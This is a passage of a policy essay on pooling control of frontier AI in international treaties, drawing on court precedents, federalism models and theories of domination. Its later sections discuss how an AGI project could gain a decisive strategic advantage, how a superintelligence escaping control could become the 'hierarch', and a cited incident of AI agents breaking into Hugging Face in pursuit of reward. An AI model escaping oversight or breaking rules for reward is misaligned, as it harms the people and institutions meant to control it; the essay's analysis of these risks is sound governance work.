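# Bounded sovereignty in international AI agreements: collective control of frontier AI only

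## What states would hand over and what they would keep

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI proposed an international agency for the most powerful AI systems. The agency would deal with existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It would not handle "issues that should be left to individual countries", such as deciding what an AI may say. Three of the company's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote the statement.

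Under bounded sovereignty, states give a collective body authority over a defined set of matters and keep authority over the rest. The matters they hand over, here the development of frontier AI, are called reserved matters. Everything they keep is called internal affairs, including taxes, policing, schools and the press. The collective body could be a large agency on the UN model, a council of a few powerful states, or a laboratory that governments own together. The United States proposed something similar for atomic energy in 1946.

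The OpenAI statement makes two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is between systems above and below some threshold of capability. An international authority could inspect systems above it, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Below it, companies and open-source projects could build what they liked without licences or audits. The second distinction is between questions about the same system. For a model above the threshold, the authority would regulate existential risk, while each country would decide what the model may say.

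This second line looks harder to hold. If the agency blocks the release of a model because it will explain to anyone who asks how to make a dangerous pathogen, the agency is making a decision about existential risk and also about what an AI may say. OpenAI also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI systems, and admitted that it didn't know how to design a mechanism for this. The statement does not specify whether those bounds include speech.

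### Frontier AI and the FLOP threshold

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The same general-purpose model may write software, answer medical questions and help plan a military operation. Developers train such a model by running a program that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication.

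As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP threshold is a limit on this total. If a treaty set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, this training run would fall below it, but the same run with twice the data would exceed it.

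Compute is an attractive measure for regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making an international authority workable.

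A compute threshold is only a proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. Engineers learn to get the same capability from less compute, so a fixed threshold gradually misses systems it was meant to cover. Chips also get cheaper, so ordinary firms eventually cross the threshold with models that are nowhere near the frontier. A treaty could avoid both problems by covering whatever counts as "frontier AI" in a given year, but then the systems under collective control would change every year without any state having agreed to the change. Either way, someone has to keep revising what the treaty covers, and the agreement needs to be clear about who does this.

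### Dividing sovereignty by subject

International law assumes that sovereignty can be divided. States hand over authority subject by subject, and the law has a few doctrines for keeping track of what they handed over. Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, took sovereignty to be an indivisible authority, necessary for social order, as Singh and Sengupta (2025) note in *Sovereign AI*. If Hobbes was right, this arrangement could not work, because a body with final authority over frontier AI would either end up with final authority over everything or not really have it over AI.

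Under the basic principle of conferred powers, an international body has only the powers its members gave it. The International Court of Justice applied this principle to the World Health Organization (WHO) in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996). The WHO's assembly had asked the Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law, in view of the effects on health and the environment. On paper, the WHO had a very wide mandate. Its constitution lists 22 functions, the last of which is to take all necessary action towards its objective, the highest possible level of health for all peoples.

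The Court refused to answer. The judges reasoned that the WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that those effects would be the same whether or not the weapons were used lawfully, so lawfulness was outside its remit. Disarmament and the use of force were matters for the UN itself. If an agency could take up such questions merely by showing that a weapon might affect its objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would mean almost nothing.

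This precedent is encouraging for anyone who hopes that a narrow AI body would stay narrow, though perhaps less so than it looks. *Advisory Jurisdiction of the ICJ*, a commentary on the case, records that jurists disagreed about whether the ruling was a step backward, and that the UN General Assembly had sent the Court a similar question. The judges gave up little by turning the WHO away, because they could still address the legality of nuclear weapons in answering the General Assembly.

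The same ruling accepts that international bodies also have implied powers, which they need to do their work but which no treaty text mentions. The main precedent is the International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949). The UN Charter does not say that the organisation may demand compensation from a government when its staff are harmed. The majority held that it could, both for its own losses and for those of the victims, because the power was essential to performing its duties.

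Hackworth (1949), in *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth*, agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses but not that it could claim for the victims'. "Powers not expressed cannot freely be implied", the judge wrote. He would have allowed only implied powers needed to use a power the treaty expressly grants. The victims' governments could still claim for them, and the members could sign an agreement if they wanted the UN to do it instead.

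The difference between these two tests would matter a good deal for AI. An agency might have an express power to inspect data centres and a general duty to prevent catastrophe. On Hackworth's test, it could enter the buildings and read the logs. On the majority's test, which measures a power against the duty, it could also argue for control of chip sales or access to electricity records, because a hidden training run would defeat its purpose. OpenAI's list of what its agency might do is open-ended, finishing with "etc." States that want a narrow agency therefore have a reason to specify its powers and limit its broad purposes.

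The concept of domestic jurisdiction defines the same boundary by what states keep. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state". The Charter does not list those matters, and a ruling that predates the UN explains why a list would have become outdated.

In November 1921 France and the local authorities in its protectorates of Tunis and Morocco issued decrees that gave French nationality to many people born there to a parent also born there. Some were British subjects, including Anglo-Maltese in Tunis, and Britain objected. France refused arbitration, so Britain took the dispute to the Council of the League of Nations. France then relied on a clause that kept the Council out of matters solely within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Council asked the Permanent Court of International Justice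 whether this clause applied, and the Court answered in *Advisory Opinion No. 4* (1923).

The judges agreed that nationality belongs in principle to each state's "reserved domain", the matters it alone controls (the reverse of "reserved matters" as used above). But they held that whether a matter is domestic is "an essentially relative question; it depends upon the development of international relations". A state that has made promises to other states about a matter has to that extent given up exclusive control of it. Britain pointed to treaties of 1856 with Morocco and 1875 with Tunis that gave its subjects special legal standing, and France replied that those treaties had lapsed. Only international law could settle that disagreement, so the dispute was not solely France's affair. The Court did not decide which side was right about the decrees.

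Two details of the judges' reasoning matter for drafting an AI treaty. First, the bar for calling a matter international was fairly low. Citing a treaty was not enough, but the legal grounds only had to support a provisional conclusion that they were relevant to the dispute. Second, the judges treated the domestic clause as an exception to the League's very wide competence, so they declined to read it broadly. A treaty that gives a body sweeping authority over AI and then exempts internal affairs risks having that exemption read narrowly too, and the WHO's members fared better by giving their organization a list of functions instead.

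International standards on discrimination and statelessness have since grown and now restrict what states may do about nationality, according to the legal scholar Laura van Waas, cited in the University of Melbourne's *Advisory Opinion No. 4 (Nationality Decrees issued in Tunis and Morocco)*, a digest of the case and its commentary. Much of this came about by treaty, and so with states' consent, but over decades it made a good part of a domestic subject an international matter. OpenAI's own example of an internal matter, what an AI may say, has already partly changed in the same way. Many states have signed human rights treaties that protect free expression, so by the 1923 test their rules on AI speech are already not purely domestic.

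The remaining power is the authority to decide which matters count as reserved. Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter exempts enforcement measures from its protection of domestic jurisdiction, and under Article 39 the Security Council determines whether a threat to the peace exists. The Charter does not define such a threat, so in practice the Council has a large say in where domestic jurisdiction stops. It needs nine votes out of fifteen and the agreement of its five permanent members. Each permanent member can therefore block a decision that would narrow its own domestic jurisdiction, which no other state can do alone. Singh and Sengupta cite the jurist Carl Schmitt, who defined sovereignty as the power to declare the exception. Whether or not one accepts that definition, a small state would have reason to look at the voting rules of an AI council before the list of reserved matters.

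### A ban, a licence or a joint project

Proposals for collective control of frontier AI can be divided into three forms according to what they would require of states. The 2023 statement contains at least the beginnings of each.

The simplest arrangement is a ban or cap. States promise not to build systems beyond a certain level, or not to advance faster than a certain rate. OpenAI suggested an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop progress towards superintelligence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argued for a prohibition to general readers. A cap can also rise in steps. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much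 smarter than people AI can get*, reported that Altman and Brockman wanted AI laboratories to agree on limits, with safeguards required before each increase, though this would bind companies and not states.

Under a ban, the collective body runs no AI and makes few judgements about particular models. It mostly has to detect violations, but this may still involve it deeply in states' internal affairs. In 2023, OpenAI argued against trying to stop superintelligence partly because doing so "would require something like a global surveillance regime".

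A licensing and inspection regime lets development continue under supervision. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out phases for building such an agency, beginning with evaluations of frontier models, and pairs the agency with domestic rules tied to compute and an agreement on advanced chips. The nuclear comparison is still used in political debate, as AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) shows. A week after that report, Sam Altman asked the Security Council for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). A licensing body needs more discretion than one that polices a ban, because it has to keep deciding whether a given model is safe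 enough, and states will not always agree with its decisions.

In the third form, governments build frontier AI together and nobody else is allowed to. OpenAI mentioned a project that major governments would set up and that "many current efforts" would join. Since that may not include every effort, a monopoly would also need a ban on outsiders. States hand over the most in this form because the collective body would itself hold the world's most capable AI, and others would depend on it for access.

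### An empty limit, or a route to domination

One criticism of bounded sovereignty is that the limit is empty. Frontier AI affects a country's economy, army, hospitals and schools, so a body that controls it has some control over all of them, and the promise to leave internal affairs alone protects only what is left. The WHO ruling offers a partial reply, since health also touches nearly everything and the Court still found that the WHO's mandate had limits. But that case was about whether an agency could ask the Court a question. An AI agency that refused to license a model for a national health service would be acting well within its mandate while also changing how a country treats its sick.

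The other complaint, which is more about power than definitions, is that the arrangement would lead to domination by the collective body or by whichever members control it. Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the other uses that power. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did much to develop the idea, uses the old example of a slave with a kind master to distinguish domination from interference. Even if the master never interferes, the slave is not free, because everything depends on the master's continued goodwill.

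Inspectors who close a data centre under a published rule, with a right of appeal to an independent court, interfere with the state that hosts it but do not dominate it. A council that could cut any country off from advanced AI whenever it liked would dominate those countries even if it never interfered. A record of good behaviour therefore cannot fully answer the complaint that an international body dominates states. The answer also depends on what would have happened if the body had wanted to behave badly.

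The complaint is strongest against a joint project with a monopoly, because such a project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in capability large enough to let it impose its will on everyone else. It also applies to looser schemes led by one state. *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) reports one such proposal, and a government not allied with Washington might well ask who would restrain the leader. But a collective body should be judged against the world without an agreement. It need not be harmless, but it has to be less bad than a world where one country or company could gain a decisive advantage and dominate everyone else without their ever having had a say in it.

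### Four questions for the evidence

Whether either complaint succeeds depends mostly on four factual questions. The first is whether a treaty can draw the line at all. It needs a test that inspectors can apply to real chips and training runs, and the test must keep identifying the dangerous systems as the technology changes.

Without a court above it, an AI body would have the final say on the limits of its own powers. In the WHO case, the International Court of Justice repeated an earlier dictum that "each organ must, in the first place at least, determine its own jurisdiction". The WHO's assembly had determined its own jurisdiction by majority vote, but the judges then disagreed with it.

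A legal opinion was enough to restrain the WHO, which had no means of overriding its members. Nobody knows whether an opinion would keep a collective body that held the most capable AI within its limits. The body also faces a commitment problem, because members must trust now that it will respect a limit it may later gain by breaking.

Conferred powers rest on consent, so they do not by themselves cover states that never agreed, yet a training run in a country outside the treaty could be as dangerous as one inside it. International law already reaches non-members to some extent. Article 2(6) of the United Nations Charter directs the UN to ensure that non-members act on its principles so far as peace and security require, and *Jural Personality of the United Nations*, a comment on the 1949 opinion, notes that the Court let the UN bring claims against any responsible government, member or not.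 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a draft agreement whose Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Other states could join the council later if they had significant power or leverage over AI development, but most do not.

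## What theory says about pooling a single power

Economists who study federal states say a central government should take over a job when the harm its members do each other by acting separately outweighs the drawbacks of putting them all under one rule. Countries can apply the same test before handing a job to an international body.

The economist Wallace Oates set out the reasoning in 1972. A town that treats its sewage badly harms the towns downriver, and since its own voters don't bear that harm, it spends too little on treatment. Economists call such an effect a spillover. A central government would take the towns downriver into account, but Oates assumed that it would impose the same policy everywhere, including places where the policy fits badly. *Optimal fiscal federalism*, a later paper in this tradition, describes a federation as a balance between the waste from spillovers and the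 waste from uniformity. Under Oates's decentralisation theorem, if nothing spills over and the central government can't do the job more cheaply, local governments will do it at least as well as any uniform policy could, because each can suit its own residents.

Frontier AI looks like a strong candidate for pooling. If a badly controlled system could kill people everywhere, almost all the harm from a reckless training run would fall outside the country that allowed it. Rules on what an AI may say are a weaker candidate, because most of their effects are domestic and countries disagree deeply about them. OpenAI proposed roughly this division in 2023.

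The test needs an estimate of the harm, though, and states don't agree on one. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely will see a cap on training as mostly a loss, especially if it expects the systems ruled out by the cap to speed up medical research or economic growth. Those benefits cross borders too. Members of an AI treaty would differ in their beliefs as well as in the preferences that Oates's account covers, so one rule for everyone could bring large losses even here.

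Larger spillovers do not always strengthen the case for a central rule. *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) describes an exception when local governments acting alone already spend more on a shared good than they would under centralisation. As spillovers grow, each gains more from its neighbours' spending, and the advantage of centralising can shrink. This would matter for AI if the leading states took more precautions on their own than a treaty would require. A treaty that encouraged them to relax those precautions could then be worse than no treaty.

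### How much a union does and who will join

States can refuse to sign a treaty, so a theory of pooling also has to explain who joins. Alesina, Angeloni and Etro, in *International Unions* (2005), modelled a group of countries that decide this for themselves. Each country spends an amount g on a public good, which for AI we can think of as precaution. A fraction β of what each member spends also benefits every other member. Countries differ only in α, which measures how much they value the good. A member's welfare is

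U = y − g + α × H(g + β × the other members' spending)

where y is income and H is a function that rises more and more slowly. In a "rigid union", all members spend the same amount and choose it by majority vote. The median country, the one in the middle of the range of preferences, therefore gets its way.

A country that joins gains the spillovers but has to live with the median's choice. If H is a logarithm, the condition for joining is fairly simple. Let N be the number of members, and let r be the union's common level of spending divided by the level the country would have chosen for itself. The country gains by joining when

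ln(1 + β(N − 1)) > r − 1 − ln r

The left side is the gain from spillovers, and the right side is the cost of uniformity, which is zero for a country that agrees with the median and grows with its distance from the median. In an invented example, a union of five has β = 0.1, so the left side is 0.34. A country that has to spend twice what it would like faces a cost of 0.31 and joins. One that has to spend two and a half times what it would like faces a cost of 0.58 and stays out. If β were 0.5, the left side would be 1.10 and even the second country would join, so larger spillovers make for larger unions.

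Alesina and colleagues then let the union handle several policies and compared two rules for choosing which to centralise. Under one, members vote on every policy with no prior limit. Under the other, they first vote on a list of policies to centralise and commit to leaving the rest alone. The union with a list has at least as many members and centralises no more policies. A majority of its members also prefer it. Because the median country always gets the common policy it wants, it would like to centralise everything once a union exists. Without a list, countries further from the median foresee this and stay out.

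The table below uses invented numbers to show how this could work for AI. Each number is a country's gain or loss if all three countries take part, compared with having no agreement.

| Country | Pooling frontier training | Pooling speech rules | Pooling both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +1 | +7 |
| B | +6 | +2 | +8 |
| C | +4 | −7 | −3 |

All three countries gain from pooling frontier training. A and B would also like common rules on what an AI may say, and they can outvote C. But C loses more from the speech rules than it gains from safer training, so it prefers no agreement to one that covers both. Suppose that without C, which has its own AI developers, pooled training is worth only 2 each to A and B. They would then get 3 and 4 from an agreement that covers both, instead of the 6 each they would get if all three countries pooled only training.

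A and B therefore have a selfish reason to promise C that speech will stay off the agenda, but they also have a reason to break the promise once C has signed. If C would lose 5 by withdrawing, it would stay and accept a loss of 3, and A and B would gain 7 and 8. C can foresee this before signing, so A and B would benefit from being unable to break the promise. This is a small version of the commitment problem.

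They could also make common speech rules between themselves and leave C out. The EU calls this enhanced cooperation, and the single currency is an example. Alesina and colleagues found that this arrangement produces a union at least as large as either voting rule does, though it can hurt the median country, which would prefer everyone to take part.

Another option is for a treaty to set a minimum standard and let stricter countries go further. In the model, the median country knows that the most cautious members will exceed the minimum, so it votes for a lower minimum and relies on them. In another invented example, three countries have a logarithmic H and β = 0.2, and the most cautious wants twice as much precaution as the median. A rigid union would set everyone's spending at 1. With a minimum standard, the union requires only 0.64, the most cautious country adds 1.1 of its own, and that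 country ends up slightly worse off than under the uniform rule. A minimum safety standard for AI might well be lower than its most worried supporters expect.

The model fits AI badly in assuming that only members receive the spillovers, though the paper states that relaxing this assumption wouldn't change the essential results. A country outside a successful ban on dangerous AI would be just as safe from other countries' systems as a member, and it could still build its own. A short list of reserved matters removes one reason to stay out of the treaty, but not this one. Members would probably need to offer outsiders something to join, such as access to chips or approved models, or penalise them for staying out.

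The real-world evidence that Alesina and colleagues offer is also rather weak. The EU's treaties left its range of powers open or vaguely defined. Their theory implies that some countries should therefore have stayed out, yet many were applying to join. The economists acknowledged this and pointed instead to signs of strain, including the EU's falling popularity and its trouble agreeing on a constitution.

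### Why a centre would keep to its limits

Alesina, Angeloni and Etro assume that a union can commit to its list. De Figueiredo (2005), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, argued that without an outside enforcer, such commitments last only if the centre and the members each have an incentive to keep their side of the bargain. The centre needs enough authority to provide shared goods and to police members who free-ride by enjoying the benefits without contributing their share, but not so much that it can take over. De Figueiredo, McFaul and Weingast (2007), in *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, stressed that reducing the risk of free-riding increases the risk of a takeover, and vice versa.

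De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in an earlier draft of *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, built their model in steps, starting with no centre. In each round, every state either contributes one unit or shirks. Each unit contributed produces θ units of benefit, which all the states share equally. Everyone is better off if all contribute, but each state does even better if it shirks while the others contribute. The states can still cooperate if each threatens to stop contributing for good as soon as anyone shirks. Whether this threat works depends on δ, the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one. With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.6 (my own illustrative numbers, not estimates from real states), cooperation can last among up to six states. With δ = 0.5, the limit is three.

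A pact among the two or three states with frontier developers might therefore need no central body, if they could see each other's training runs and cared enough about the future. A state that expected to win a decisive strategic advantage by cheating would care much less, because nobody could punish it afterwards.

When states can't see who is shirking, they can appoint a centre to find out. In the model, the centre catches a shirker with probability q and imposes a fine f. Contributing costs one unit, so states contribute as long as q × f is at least 1. If the centre catches half of all shirkers, the fine must be at least twice what a state gains by shirking.

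The centre also holds everyone's contributions and could keep them. In each round it returns a share x of each state's contribution, and the shared project then multiplies the returned amount by θ. States leave if x is below 1/θ, because they would get back less than they put in. If they demand a share above δ, the centre does better by taking everything at once than by waiting for its small cut in later rounds. With θ = 1.5 and δ = 0.8, any share between 0.67 and 0.80 can last.

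Such a range exists only if θ × δ is at least 1. Under the same condition, any number of states could cooperate without a centre if they could see who was cheating. So in this version of the model, a centre that states can keep honest is useful only for detecting cheats, unless it is also better at providing the shared good. This gives some support to an AI body whose main job is inspection.

Where the share ends up within the range depends on whether the states react together. If some states consider 0.7 unacceptable and others will tolerate it, the centre has little reason to fear a joint reaction. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that a constitution solves this by fixing in advance the point at which everyone will react. The states can then hold the centre to 0.80, the best terms for them that it will accept. The text of a treaty can therefore restrain a centre even without a court, because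 each member knows which act will make the others react.

This seems to me the best theoretical argument for drawing the limit narrowly and precisely.

A published figure for training compute gives every member the same way to tell whether the body has overstepped. If the treaty instead lets the body act against "catastrophic risk", members will argue about whether it has overstepped, which will delay any response. Even a clear limit may not be enough if the body violates it against one small state at a time, since the others would have to give up the benefits of cooperation to defend a country they may not care about.

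In the model so far, states can leave for free. De Figueiredo and Weingast added a cost of leaving, which moved the terms in the centre's favour. If leaving costs half a unit, and the centre collects that payment, the shares that can last fall to between 0.60 and 0.72. If leaving costs a full unit, the best share that states can enforce is 0.64, which is below the 0.67 they need to break even, so states that foresaw this would not join. The centre also gives the worst terms to the members that would find it hardest to leave. If it writes the rules itself, it makes leaving as costly as it can without deterring states from joining.

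An AI inspectorate would meet the conditions for restraint fairly well. Its members could punish it by withholding the money, staff and access to data centres it depended on, and a state that left would still have its own AI industry. The inspectorate would be weaker at policing. It might have a good chance of detecting a very large training run, but it is hard to think of a fine that would deter the United States or China if either expected cheating to bring lasting military superiority. Deterrence would have to come from the other great power.

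On these conditions, a joint project with a monopoly is more likely to be too strong, whereas an inspectorate is more likely to be too weak. The project could probably deter cheats, because it would control the most capable systems and access to them. But members that had closed their own laboratories would find it very hard to leave, and the project would need their contributions less once it had built the AI. The threat of a collective refusal to contribute, which restrains the centre in the model, would then have little effect.

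### A power to interfere that nobody uses

Suppose a body with the world's most capable AI left its members' schools, taxes and newspapers alone for fifty years. On Philip Pettit's republican account of domination, that would not show that the members were free. Pettit argued in *Legitimate International Institutions* that international agencies can dominate the states they regulate, just as states can dominate individuals. Democratic control helps make a state legitimate towards its citizens, and Pettit asked what could help make an agency legitimate towards its member states.

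Republican theorists would ask who controls the pooled power, because interference does not dominate people who control it. In one of Pettit's examples, a drinker gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. When the friend refuses to open the cupboard at midnight, the drinker may be annoyed but is still in charge. States that gave a body power over frontier training, and could take it back by an agreed procedure, would be in much the same position. They would have to share this control on roughly equal terms, because a procedure that only two members could start would protect only those two.

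A treaty clause that protects internal affairs does not by itself give members such control, because it limits the body's authority but not its capabilities. The WHO could not take over a country's schools even if its staff wanted to. A joint project with a monopoly on frontier AI might be able to, and its members would escape domination only if they had some way to stop it. They would need something close to the conditions in de Figueiredo's model, which are a shared understanding of what counts as a violation and the ability to punish one together.

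Liberals in the tradition of Isaiah Berlin reply that people are free to the extent that others do not interfere with them. On the strictest version of this view, a power that goes unused for fifty years takes away no freedom in that time. Liberals add that the republican standard is impossible to meet. Any group of neighbours could gang up on the house next door, and any three large states on a small one, so if the ability to interfere were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated.

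The strict version has trouble with the slave of a kind master, whom it seems to count as free as long as the kindness lasts. Liberal critics of Pettit such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have a better reply. They argue that unused power reduces freedom to the extent that it makes interference likely. On this view, a long record of restraint is relevant but not decisive. A body with a 1% chance each year of turning on its members would have about a 60% chance of going fifty years without doing so, and its members would have been at serious risk throughout.

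Once liberals consider how likely a body is to misuse its power, they have good reason to want many of the same checks as republicans. The two sides would still disagree about an unchecked body that was certain to behave well, but nobody could be certain of that with a new institution and a new technology. They would also disagree about how much control over the body to give up for safety. If every extra veto makes it easier for a member to cheat, a liberal can weigh the risk of cheating against the risk of misuse and may accept less control, a trade that a republican will find harder to make.

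However, republicans can't simply reject the body. *The Globalized Republican Ideal* (Pettit, 2016) calls for a world in which no people is dominated by other states, an international agency or a multinational corporation. A country without its own frontier AI might therefore be less dominated under a collective body in which it had a real share of control than under no agreement. Pettit's ideal also requires that states not dominate their own people, but a body that stays out of internal affairs can't prevent that.

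Pettit holds that only states that represent their people can validly claim a right not to be dominated by outsiders. *The Domination of States* (2016) challenges this restriction. Applying it in an AI treaty could deter China, one of the two countries whose participation matters most. China's one-party government would be unlikely to sign a treaty that protected only democracies from domination.

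## Whether a body that controls the strongest AI can be held to its limits

Members can hold a collective body to its limits only while they can still punish it. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could escape that pressure and in effect become a world government. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people. Forethought published the note as work in progress and called its policy conclusions weakly held, but the steps in its argument are clear enough to test.

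### How a project could become a government

The argument assumes that alignment works, meaning that developers can get an AI to pursue the goals they intend. The project then has to decide whose instructions its AGI will follow. The obvious choice is its own governing board, which would settle unclear cases and could change the AGI's rules. By controlling the AGI, the board would also control the later systems that the AGI helps to build.

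The next step is an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else is far behind, which could give it a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought suggests that such a project might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The board would then decide what happened to the world. It might share the technology or give power back, but nobody could force it to.

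For this to happen, the jump in capability would have to be fast, sustained and concentrated. A fast jump leaves other countries little time to react, and a sustained one continues until the gap is enormous. In a concentrated jump, the project does most of the work itself and doesn't depend on outsiders who could cut off its supplies. Forethought claims only that nobody can rule these conditions out.

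On this account, a private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can watch it and take it over. A project run by one government is harder to stop, though other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights, the numbers that make up the trained AI. A coalition of governments would be harder still to stop, because it would have more military power and fewer enemies, and it might include the whole chip supply chain. Including more countries therefore makes an AI treaty more effective but also removes most of the outside checks on the body it creates.

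Forethought prefers a coalition anyway, because several governments with real control could stop one of them from turning the project into an autocracy. It would also make the founding terms explicitly interim. Members would agree in advance to renegotiate after a set number of years, because by then they will understand the problem better and have advanced AI to help them. The members of the satellite organisation Intelsat also agreed in advance to renegotiate their terms.

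If the founding terms expire on a fixed date, the project may gain its decisive advantage before then. Whoever controls the project at that point could refuse to renegotiate, or could dictate the new terms. Members would be safer if the terms expired when the AI reached an agreed level of capability, well below the dangerous one, and if the project had to stop training until members agreed on new terms.

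Forethought recommends offering countries outside the project major benefits and credible reassurances that it won't violate their sovereignty later. Without these, they might steal the model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack. But Forethought would have democracies run the project, with fixed and weighted votes, and is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power, so China would have to rely on the reassurances alone.

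### Whether the lead would be decisive

If alignment fails, the board will not control the AI, and a treaty clause limiting the board's authority would not restrain an AI that ignored the board. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch". They cite investigations of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that AIs already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

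The step from an intelligence explosion to a decisive advantage is more disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a lead of months could be enough for a decisive military advantage, even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes these claims as typical of people who expect the leader in AI to dominate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that very advanced AI might defeat a rival with today's systems but not a rival whose systems are only slightly worse. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also stresses the size of the gap. If Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would probably keep its standing, even if the United States reached superintelligence a week earlier.

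A large lead is hard to keep if rivals can steal the technology. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wrote in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that frontier companies were far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing it. By default, he expected other states to stay close behind the leader, limited mainly by how much computing power they had to run what they stole. Theft would be an awkward safeguard against domination by a collective body, because it would also give frontier AI to states outside the treaty, which the treaty exists to prevent.

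To impose its will on a nuclear power, a project would also have to prevent retaliation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralise a nuclear arsenal and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. The security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez that nobody can be nearly certain a first strike will work, because nobody can test it on the real target. A strike that destroyed 95% of a 600-warhead arsenal would leave 30 warheads.

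A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why near-certainty matters so much. Let π be the chance that a first strike succeeds, I its cost, and D the damage from retaliation if it fails. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

(I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose that I is 10 and D is 1,000 (invented numbers). With an even chance of success, the prize would have to be worth 1,020 to justify an attack. At 95% it would have to be worth 63, and at 99% only 20. When confidence is already high, a small increase therefore removes most of what still deters an attacker. The same paper then assumes that an AGI race has no equivalent of retaliation because the winner would dominate completely, but Fearon and others dispute that assumption.

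AI might supply the missing confidence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead could let one power disarm its rivals. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that if AI speeds up research, ways to defeat systems such as missile submarines could appear much faster than anyone can modify them. The United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020, expects to finish it in 2031 and plans to use the class until late in the century. Winter-Levy and Lalwani themselves consider cyberattacks the most plausible route to disarming a rival, because even a command bunker 700 metres underground depends on networks to reach its weapons.

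They are more optimistic about politics. According to a summary of the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, armed forces take far longer to absorb a breakthrough than scientists take to make one, and the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because the monopoly lasted four years and the country had only a handful of bombs for much of that time.

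LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race to build it will not rule the world, and that if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in serious danger, whoever wins.

A decisive advantage over the United States or China looks possible, though far from assured. But most countries that might join an AI treaty have no nuclear weapons, so the best reasons to doubt such an advantage don't apply to them. A collective body with a moderate lead, or the backing of two great powers, could dominate Kenya or Portugal even if it couldn't disarm Russia.

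### Why a promise to hold back is hard to believe

A body that might gain this much power would presumably promise not to abuse it. Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006) explain why such a promise can fail even when keeping it would benefit both sides and neither has misjudged the other.

Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning and loses 20 in the fighting, so each can expect 30. An agreement to share equally would give each 50. But one country is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage that would let it take everything without losses. The other country can't rely on its rival's promise to share, so it attacks now and expects 30 instead of nothing. Each country expects 20 less than it would have received if the rising country could have bound itself to share equally.

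This is the most dangerous form of the commitment problem. For states considering a joint project, the equivalent of attacking is to refuse to join, or to join but keep a secret programme in case the project is used against them.

Whether a rival would go to war over AI is uncertain. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the programme, and both leading AI countries have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Brundage adds that the Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutually assured destruction, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

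### How a country could show restraint

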